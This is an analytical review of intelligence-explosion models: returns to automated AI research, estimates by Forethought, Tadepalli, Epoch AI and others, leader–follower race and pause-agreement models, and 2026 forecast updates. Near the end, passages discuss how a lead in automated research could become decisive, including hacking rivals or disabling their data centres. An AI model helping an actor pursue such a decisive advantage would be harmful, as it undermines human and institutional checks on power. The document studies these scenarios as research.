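If *r* is 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 275 days. Nobody expects infinite progress, so the formula must stop applying before then. If *r* is 0.8, progress keeps slowing, but software still becomes more than a hundred times better in the first year. Forethought makes the same point with an *r* of 0.7, which gives a 30-fold improvement in a bit under a year. AI perhaps improves that fast today, with the help of growing hardware.

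The two cases are also hard to tell apart early on. After two doublings, they differ by only nine days.

### Forethought's estimates

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Forethought gives most weight to the estimate for image recognition, which is 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

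Forethought then adjusts these figures by judgement. They leave out gains from fine-tuning and from the tools built around a model, which might double *r*. They also measure only how efficiently a program does an old task, and counting its ability to do new ones might double *r* again. This gives a range of 1 to 4. Because the data come from years when computing power was growing, Forethought lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. Each of these adjustments is larger than the gap between the image recognition estimate and the threshold, so the historical data don't establish whether *r* is above the threshold.

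In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate a chance of about 50% that the software loop alone sustains acceleration, if nobody deliberately slows it. Their estimate rises to about 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90% if robots build the chip factories too. Each cycle of these wider loops takes longer because the hardware has to be manufactured.

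*r* must eventually fall to zero, whatever its value today, because a fixed set of chips limits how capable AI can become. Forethought sees no reason why that limit should be just above human ability. It adds that if AI takes over the research sooner, more easy improvements will be left, so *r* is more likely to be above 1 then.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Measuring software quality with a single number implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that if this were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His model separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much research AI produces on those tasks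 per unit of computing power, so it rises when AI does them better as well as when it uses less computing power.

The model needs both because research tasks depend on one another. If AI can do a share *α* of the tasks and humans must do the rest, then even unlimited AI labour cannot raise research above

$$R_{\max} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

Here *L* is what the human researchers would achieve without AI, and *σ* measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for *σ*, automating half the tasks allows at most 5.9 times as much research as humans alone could do, and automating 90% raises that limit to about 370 times. Efficiency gains without capability gains therefore run into this limit. Capability gains without efficiency gains also fail to sustain acceleration, because they spread the same chips over more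 tasks without adding any AI labour.

Each kind of progress has its own returns, and both must exceed 1:

$$r_E = \frac{g_{\text{efficiency}}}{g_{\text{research}}} > 1, \qquad r_C = \frac{g_{\text{capability}}}{(1-\sigma)\,g_{\text{research}}} > 1$$

The *g* terms are yearly growth rates on a logarithmic scale, and growth in capability is the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year (a rate of 0.92), while the number of research staff at the leading companies has grown 2.4-fold a year (0.86). The efficiency returns are therefore 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, barely above the threshold.

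Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from METR's time horizon. If AI can do every task up to a certain length, a longer horizon automates more of the work. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to humans. After removing the part of the horizon's growth that came from extra training computation, he gets capability returns of 3.45. That is well above 1, but the estimate rests on little data about long tasks, since only 15 of the tasks he used took people longer than four hours. Using his lowest estimate for the spread of task lengths would cut the returns to about 1.4. With that estimate, they would fall below 1 if extra work on one task could not make up at all for a shortfall on another.

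To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence and the model leaves out important parts of research. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws.

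The growth rate of efficiency is also the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. Explosions occurred in none of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli's figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates, three of which lie between 0.92 and 1.17. The fourth is 0.09 because it counts only improvements that work equally well at any model size. Leaving it out would raise the efficiency returns to about 1.26, and relying on it alone would lower them to 0.1.

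### What could hold the loop back

#### Experiments need chips

On fixed hardware, a growing number of AI researchers must share the same chips for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in Ajeya Cotra's calculation for Anthropic, doubling the researchers without running more experiments raises research output by only 41%, and *r* would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, and counting the chips used for them as a research input would lower his efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8.

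Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If each doubling of software quality also doubles the number of experiments the chips can run, the threshold returns to 1. Researchers can also learn from small tests. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. Automated researchers could catch more mistakes before a run starts and stop unpromising runs earlier.

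This reply works only if experiments can stay small while models improve. If researchers must test each idea in a training run as large as the best model's, a better algorithm produces a stronger model but doesn't reduce the computing power each test needs. The data don't settle which view is right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to measure whether labour can replace computing power in AI research. The result was that labour replaces it easily when all research computing is counted as the input, but not at all when only frontier-sized experiments are counted.

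Companies may also be unwilling to give automated researchers enough chips. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical 2025 post, argued that laboratories had too few to spare, and that AI research depends on hunches about messy data that no simple score can capture. A reader replied that the argument for an intelligence explosion concerns AI that outperforms people at the whole job, including the messy parts. The claim about chips has held up less well than the one about hunches. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, though it did not say how large the share had become.

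#### Some innovations pay off only at large scale

Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared an older type of language model with the Transformer, the design behind today's models. The modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older model with 10¹⁵ training operations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as many operations. Much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones that helped more as companies trained larger models. If automated research accelerated itself on fixed hardware, that benefit would stop growing.

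Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training computation. Once *A* reaches *T*, better algorithms don't increase capability until the company gets more chips.

They also reply that researchers may have found improvements that suit large models because their employers were building larger models every year. Under a lasting shortage of chips, people or AI systems would look for improvements that suit the hardware they have, as many university groups already do. Better training data may be another way around the problem. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which data explains better than scale. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so extending their results to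 frontier models means extrapolating across at least five orders of magnitude.

The two corrections move *r* in opposite directions. Epoch AI's best guess is that better software now cuts the training computation needed for a given result tenfold a year, with a range from 2-fold to 50-fold. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, the tenfold estimate would put *r* at 2.7. The experiments on scale account for only a 2.23-fold yearly gain, which would put *r* at 0.93. Epoch AI concludes that an explosion is less likely than earlier studies suggested but still possible.

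#### Training runs take time

The largest AI models take months to train. If every generation of automated researchers takes that long, progress can't speed up much, however clever the researchers are.

Forethought thinks training time is more likely to delay an intelligence explosion than to prevent it, because a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, it could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. It could also rely more on fine-tuning and on better tools around an existing model, which take less time. But using efficiency gains to save time leaves less for making models stronger, and training runs would still take some time.

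#### Parallel researchers repeat each other's work

Growth models usually assume that twice as many researchers produce somewhat less than twice the progress, because different teams sometimes make the same discovery. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this assumption is too generous, because it still implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any amount of time. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then build on the results.

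AI research has the same kind of limits. Some computations within an experiment must wait for earlier ones to finish, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. A million AI researchers also need a million useful things to do and must learn from one another's results. Trammell calls the tools for dividing and recombining such work "parallelization technology". If these tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology as a whole, the explosion happens later. If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automated research raises the rate of progress once but doesn't keep raising it.

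Trammell himself offers several replies. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately, so the switch from people to AI could bring a large one-time gain in coordination. Individual AI researchers could also become better at choosing what to study, which would speed up progress without adding more researchers. Copies with the same knowledge tend to make the same mistakes, but he thinks developers will eventually be able to make them more varied than the members of a human team.

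He proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of the small model NanoGPT, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues report a related test in which METR varied the money spent. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while returns to human labour fell much more slowly. The result comes from a single run, so it is better evidence that the agents' progress levels off than of how much spending it takes to reach that point.

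### Fading, steady and diverging growth

Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that AI does all the research. They ask how much a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of new improvements through all routes combined, with people and chips held fixed. If the rate rises by less than 1%, growth fades. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth stays exponential, and if it rises by more, progress accelerates by itself.

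To connect this with data, they split the loop into three links. More research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce a higher ECI score, and a higher score makes research more productive. Multiplying the links gives

$$1 \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

The return to research is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year. ECI rises by 6.5 points when the logarithm of effective compute rises by one. The gain in research productivity per ECI point, *ε*, is unknown, and it must exceed about 15% for automated research to keep accelerating by itself.

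Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain with Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 9% per point. Even with the fourfold figure, which is probably too high, they conclude that automated research was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. Cotra later estimated a tenfold speed-up in labour, but under her formula this raises research output only about threefold, so it does little to change the conclusion.

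The 15% threshold is uncertain. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the threshold would fall to 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. If an equal rise in effective compute adds only 4 points, as Ho and colleagues' LLaMA estimate implies, the threshold would rise to 25%. Cunningham and colleagues also expect *ε* to grow as models become more useful in research, so an average over past models is weak evidence about the next ones.

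Meeting the condition once does not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computation, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computation to zero, training as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Progress could also accelerate mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and be much slower in work that matters more to the economy.

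Even if progress keeps accelerating, it need not head towards infinity. In the usual equations, progress that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity by a fixed date, as in the example with *r* at 1.2. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in steps, and Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. A finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity, so progress can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

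Ord thinks generations are very unlikely to shrink this way, since some training and testing will always take time. He finds it plausible that growth would instead steepen while AI takes over the research and shortens each generation, then settle into a much faster exponential once generations can't get any shorter, and finally level off near some limit. Ruling out infinite growth is not very reassuring, because software that doubled with each one-month generation would still improve about 4,000-fold in a year.

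Early data could not show whether capability was on course to reach infinity by a fixed date. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but capability would still be finite on every future date if the pattern continued.

### When a steep slope looks like a jump

None of these models requires a sudden jump. Forethought states that its argument rests on ordinary software improvements feeding back into research. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes only 11% less time than the one before. Staff who used every new version would notice progress speeding up but no single leap.

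Crossing the threshold would have a gradual effect, unlike in Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of the nuclear reactor. If *r* rose from 0.99 to 1.01, then after ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement), the next doubling would take about 7% less time than the first, instead of 7% more. A reactor passes through thousands of generations in moments, whereas AI software would need weeks for each doubling. A true jump would require something else, such as a new kind of algorithm that brings years of progress at once. Automated researchers might find one, but the loop can accelerate without it.

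To people outside the company, the appearance of a jump depends on how many doublings fit between two releases. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a doubling of effective compute adds about 2.8 points to the ECI. If each doubling of software quality is worth the same, the two cases from the first table can be converted into months ahead of the current trend of 14 points a year:

| Time since the last release | Months early if *r* = 0.8 | Months early if *r* = 1.2 |
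|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 6 months | 4.5 | 16 |

A single release has to be about five months ahead of trend to stand out from the usual scatter. If a company released a model every month, the public would therefore see rapid progress but no single release that stood out. If the company instead released nothing for six months, the accelerating loop would put its next release 16 months ahead of trend, even though there had been no jump inside the company. Even the fading loop would put that release 4.5 months ahead, nearly as large a jump as Claude Mythos Preview's on Anthropic's index.

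If training a new generation of models takes at least three months and research keeps speeding up, each generation will be a bigger improvement than the one before, and even the company's own staff will get the gains in large steps. They would still have some warning from partly trained versions and from smaller improvements to existing models.

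## Whether the leader would pull away from its rivals

If several companies automate their research at about the same time, the number of months between them may stay the same while the difference in capability grows. The following case is an illustration, not a forecast. Let *C* be capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index above today's level, growing at a rate of

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = 14 \times 2^{C/14} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C(t) = -14\,\log_2(1 - t\ln 2)$$

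with *t* in years. The leader starts at today's pace of 14 points a year, and its pace doubles with every 14 points it gains. An identical follower starts three months later and copies nothing, so it repeats the leader's path exactly. A slower follower also starts three months late, but progresses only 80% as fast as the leader did at the same level of capability.

| Years since the leader's start | Leader's pace (points a year) | Leader's gain | Gap to identical follower | Gap to slower follower | Lag of slower follower |
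|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 months |
| 0.5 | 21 | 8.6 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 months |
| 0.75 | 29 | 14.8 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 46 | 23.9 | 9.0 | 13.0 | 4.8 months |
| 1.25 | 105 | 40.7 | 16.8 | 24.3 | 5.4 months |

The identical follower is always three months behind, but its gap in points more than quadruples within a year. At today's pace, gaining 16.8 points would take over 14 months. The formula reaches infinity after 1.44 years, so it must stop being accurate before then, and the last row is the least believable. If progress slowed instead, a three-month lag would equal fewer and fewer points.

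The lag in time determines how long the leader is the only one with a given ability. The gap in capability matters more in a direct contest, such as when one side's hacking agents attack the other side's defences.

### What would change the lag

Followers shorten their lag behind the leader by copying its work, hiring its staff, stealing from it and using its models. The lag grows if the leader has better hardware, earns more revenue or keeps its work secret. Automating AI research would change most of these factors.

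Staff moving to rivals would probably matter less if agents ran most experiments, because more of what a company had learned would be in records it could restrict access to. Stealing a model would matter more if the model could do research, because the thief would get a research workforce, limited only by the chips available to run it, instead of just a product.

Using the leader's models could become the fastest way for rivals to catch up. Parker Whitfill, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines that OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A rival could then use GPT-8 to train its own GPT-9 and take the lead without paying for the generations in between. He asks whether OpenAI could stop this by legal or technical means. Replies suggest that OpenAI could keep its best models internal and sell weaker or narrower ones. It could also limit how much outsiders use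 a model, which would work if automated research takes a lot of computation.

Access to the leader's public models helps rivals less the longer the leader waits to release them. In the few cases with usable dates, the best internal models were typically two to four points ahead of the public ones. At the current pace, a rival that did its research with public models would therefore have tools about two to three and a half months out of date. If progress sped up and the delay stayed the same, those tools would be further behind in capability, and the leader would also have more reason to lengthen the delay.

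If AI did the research, an advantage in chips would matter more than it does now, because chips would provide the researchers as well as run the experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026) estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs, one frontier developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. Under Cotra's formula, in which labour and experiments count equally, a company with half its rival's chips and an equally good human staff produces 71% of its rival's output. If chips provide all the labour too, it produces only 50%.

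Revenue has a less certain effect. A company with a better model can earn more money and buy more chips, but if it reserves its best model for research, it has to earn that money with a weaker one. Rivals can match the weaker model sooner, and many customers will accept something slightly worse if it is much cheaper. The leader would then depend on investors willing to fund it on the strength of a model it isn't yet selling.

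Secrecy about research tools slows rivals, but it can also slow the leader if the leader needs their ideas. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development as a network of developers who pass advances to one another. In its scenario of global competition, no bloc can sustain accelerating progress alone. Transfers between the leading blocs raise the network's reproduction number, a measure of how much further progress each advance sets off, to about 1.15, above the threshold of 1 needed for acceleration. AGI arrives after about nine years, sooner than in the other scenarios, because competition draws in more resources. But superintelligence takes another 4.4 years, longer than in the scenario with open exchange. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. A leader that could sustain acceleration alone would lose much less by cutting itself off.

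### Why followers give up or fight back

The lag also depends on whether a follower keeps investing. Economists have studied this choice in patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery wins a patent and the others get little or nothing.

In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can end a patent race. In their simplest model, two firms gain experience at the same fixed speed, and more experience means a better chance of discovery. The patent is worth pursuing for one firm but not for two. The firm that started earlier always has more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where staying in the race is profitable even against a competitor. The later firm would then have to drop out. Both firms can foresee this, so the later firm drops out at once and saves the cost.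 Economists call this preemption, and it occurs even though the later firm could have made the discovery first by luck.

The result changes if the follower can overtake, or leapfrog, the leader. This can happen when research has stages, because a firm that is behind may get lucky in the first stage and enter the second before its rival. Leapfrogging is also possible when progress is hidden. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm chooses its effort without seeing what the other is doing in the same period. It can take one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost.

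Suppose the patent is worth 20, taking one step costs 1, and sprinting, or taking two steps at once, costs 3. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader were sure to take one step, the follower would sprint and tie. If the leader were sure to sprint, the follower would quit, and the leader would not have needed to sprint. In the only stable outcome, both choose at random. The leader sprints 70% of the time, and the follower quits 80% of the time and sprints otherwise. A follower two steps behind always quits, and the leader then slows to one step at a time. As the delay in observing the rival approaches zero, even a one-step lead becomes enough to end the race.

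In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) model a race in which luck affects progress throughout. In their main model, the leader puts in more effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage race. The follower may stay in the race, but it invests less because it is less likely to win, so it tends to fall further behind.

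Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, reached nearly the opposite result by changing one assumption. In the earlier models with luck, unfinished work within a stage was worth nothing, so a firm that had spent a year on a stage was no closer to completing it than one that had just started. Doraszelski let a firm's accumulated knowledge directly raise its chance of success. A firm with a lot of knowledge can then reduce its effort, because its past work may still bring success, while a firm with less has to compensate by working harder. As the race goes on, the follower works harder than the leader. One of his examples is the Human Genome Project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after the company Celera challenged it.

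| Assumption | Effect on the follower |
|---|---|
| Progress is visible and nobody can overtake | Quits, however small the lead |
| Progress is partly hidden, or research has stages | Competes while it is close |
| Luck decides each stage, and unfinished work has no value | Invests less than the leader |
| Accumulated knowledge keeps its value | Eventually invests more than the leader |

Laboratory experiments provide little support for the idea that followers become discouraged. In *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, which tested Harris and Vickers's model, leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. One result does fit the theory. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that players made the most effort when they were tied.

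AI companies have so far behaved more like the firms in Doraszelski's model. There is no single finish line, the runner-up still has paying customers, and companies hide much of their progress. OpenAI kept competing after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and was selling a model of similar general ability 16 days later.

Automated research could discourage the leader's rivals from investing. Doraszelski finds that a follower may invest less early in a race if knowledge has increasing returns, meaning that each addition to a firm's knowledge helps more than the one before. AI that speeds up AI research fits that description fairly well. Investors might also stop funding a company that they expect to fall further behind every month. But they would need to know how fast the leader was progressing, and the leader's secrecy would make that harder.

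### A follower that learns from the leader

Three economic models from 2026 apply similar reasoning to AI. Only the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that better AI speeds up research. It covers two countries, a leader and a follower, as they progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability is 0 at the first milestone and 1 at the second, and the leader takes 18 months to get from one to the other at full speed. With the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the second milestone as at the first.

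The follower progresses through its own research and through what it learns from the leader:

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = \text{own research} + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

*F* is the leader's capability, *F*<sub>B</sub> is the follower's, and *δ* is the share of the gap between them that copying closes each month, which is 10.6%. Copying is faster when the gap is larger and stops when the follower catches up.

The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. The two differ because the follower gets less and less from copying as it approaches. If its own research runs at a constant speed *a* and the initial gap is *G*, it needs

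$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months to close it. Gan took the six and the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and worked backwards, which implies that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from copying. Nobody has measured this share. With a lag of four or eight months instead of six, the constant-speed formula gives 94% or 58%.

In this model, the leader's capability advantage grows even as the follower's time lag shrinks. Solving Gan's equations for a race in which nobody pauses puts the follower at about 0.36 on the capability scale when the leader reaches 1. The leader passed that level about five months earlier, so the lag has shrunk by a month, but the capability gap has grown more than tenfold, from 0.06 to about 0.64.

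Better security would protect the leader more than moderate limits on the follower's own research would. Halving the rate of copying raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. These figures exclude the cost of either measure.

Gan mainly asks whether the two countries could agree to pause. In the model, computing power doubles every six months even during a pause, so a country that secretly resumed research would progress faster the later it started. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, though the capability gap stays the same. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when a country has less time to respond. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive for the countries to accept after 18.9 months. Halving its cost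 extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these exact times mean little, but the shrinking response time depends much less on those choices.

### Hidden leads and the choice to slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two competing firms would slow down without an agreement. Each firm chooses a speed between zero and one, while safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, less than one. If the better of the two models gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*.

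The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises the risk of racing:

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing, or keeping pace with safety |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Keeping pace with safety, but not racing from every starting point |

Below the lower limit, the extra profit from racing outweighs the danger even if both firms race. Between the limits, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither wants to slow down while the other races. Above the upper limit, a leader can gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

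Hidden models make restraint harder in the middle case. If a firm's progress becomes visible only after a delay *L*, it can race for that long before its rival responds, gaining a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the speed at which safety advances as a fraction of full speed. If *g* is one half and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed progress. The rival can't erase the lead afterwards, because neither firm can go faster than full speed. If the delay is too long, the lead is worth the risk of starting a race, and restraint breaks down. The paper therefore suggests that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators such as METR track their internal models.

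The maximum speed in this model never rises, so a hidden lead stays the same size. If the firms' research sped up as their AI systems improved, a three-month head start would produce a growing gap in capability, as in the illustration at the start of this section. That should make cheating more tempting, but the model does not include this effect.

The companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. In the paper's model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot restart. The danger comes only from developing more advanced technology, so the risk ends when both firms have stopped.

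If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition pushes the technology further than a firm without an active competitor would take it, but only up to a limit. That limit is the point where a firm would stop even if it wrongly believed that its rival was about to stop at its current level.

The limit can disappear if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. In one numerical example, firms could race forever only if they took more than 15 units of time on average to notice. That is a long time when future profits lose about 10% of their value per unit, but the example also assumes a very high risk of disaster, which gives the firms a strong reason to stop.

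Distrust makes racing much more likely. In the next version of the model, each firm may be a type that never stops. With low trust, every outcome is a race until disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can hurt at intermediate levels of trust because a firm loses little by continuing until it has confirmed that its rival stopped. If both firms wait for that confirmation, neither stops. In one example, a firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Stopping together is possible if detection takes more than about 2.3 units of time, and stopping first is worthwhile if detection takes less than about 0.6. Between those values, the firms always race.

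### Could a lead of months be decisive?

Using published estimates of the returns to AI research, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress after full automation could rise tenfold within about a year and a half, if nothing else held it back. A three-month lag would then equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. They think a state could use such an acceleration to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, especially in cyberspace. Laws, rivals and institutions restrain a powerful actor only as long as it can't vastly outthink them. The scenario *AI 2027* starts from a similar position, with the leading company's rivals three to nine months behind.

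The same paper lists several reasons for doubt. Advances may spread to rivals quickly. AI may become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, giving others time to respond. New technologies need experiments, factories, materials and often permits, and AI can speed up some of these only a little. In areas where defence is easier than attack, a large gap in capability might even make conflict less likely.

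Much therefore depends on whether the leader can use its advantage before its rivals catch up. Breaking into a rival's computers might take days, so a company three months ahead could do it while its rivals still lacked the same ability. Building a new class of weapon in large numbers would probably take years, so the company could do that only if its lead lasted much longer or kept growing, and if its rivals did not respond in the meantime.

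Another objection is that power requires many skills, and that uneven progress in them averages out between rivals. Each skill may improve in bursts, as people start to work on it seriously and find the easy gains, but different companies will have their bursts in different skills. Suppose a company's lead in each of 25 skills varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of six months. Its average lead then has a standard deviation of only 6/√25, or 1.2 months. No company would be far ahead overall, even though large leads in single skills were common.

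This argument works only if the skills are fairly independent, and automated research would make them less so. A company whose research speeds up is likely to gain in many areas at once. If the correlation between the 25 leads is 0.5, the standard deviation of their average rises from 1.2 to 4.3 months. Averaging also doesn't help if a single skill is enough to do serious damage. With 25 independent skills, a company would typically be about a year ahead in its best one. Mythos Preview was mildly uneven in this way, with a larger lead in cybersecurity than in general ability.

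In Gan's model, whether a lead is decisive depends on how "decisive" is defined. In one scenario, the follower secretly resumes research at the start of a 36-month pause and the leader does not respond. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen model after a year, but it can then no longer copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level and date. When the leader resumes, it still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The follower's lead of up to two years therefore does not change the outcome if winning means reaching that milestone first, but the follower wins before the leader resumes if it can use that lead to disable the leader's data centres.

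Chan and colleagues warn that the mere prospect of a decisive lead could prompt other states to threaten or take preemptive action. This would give the leader another reason to hide how fast it was progressing, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes voluntary restraint harder.

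## What forecasters expected and what happened

The value of a few months' lead depends on the pace of progress, which several forecasters have predicted with dates and numbers. In 2026, most of them expected AI to speed up AI research less than METR later estimated. Forecasts of very fast progress in 2025 had overestimated the pace.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates all coding and then becomes superintelligent, both during 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but that AGI would more likely than not arrive later.

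Progress was at first slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At 65%, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between about August 2027 and late 2028.

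*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) also forecasts particular milestones, including the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier.

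METR's report on Anthropic changed their forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, all the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. A company with such an AI would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. The earliest previous forecast was Kokotajlo's, which gave even odds of such an AI before 2029. The authors also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

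METR estimates that AI caused about 80% of a doubling in Anthropic's pace. From this, Lifland and colleagues derive a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which matches 2^0.8, or 1.74. *AI 2027* places that speed-up five months later. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that speed-up by November.

The scenario therefore overestimated progress on benchmarks and similar measures in 2025 but underestimated AI's contribution to research in 2026. The second comparison is much less certain. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, its own contribution was between 1.2 and 2.4, and hardly anyone would have been surprised by a figure near 1.2.

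### Other forecasts for 2026

Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In the spring, this looked about right. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Greenblatt put the true gain in labour productivity from Claude Mythos Preview at a factor of about 1.6, whereas Anthropic's staff had reported a factor of four. Todd calculates that a gain of 1.6 would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2.

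Greenblatt's forecast was too low by METR's central estimate, compared with either the overall factor of 2 or the 1.7 due to AI, but the forecast's upper end is within METR's range. The spring and autumn estimates can also both be right if AI became much more helpful between the two.

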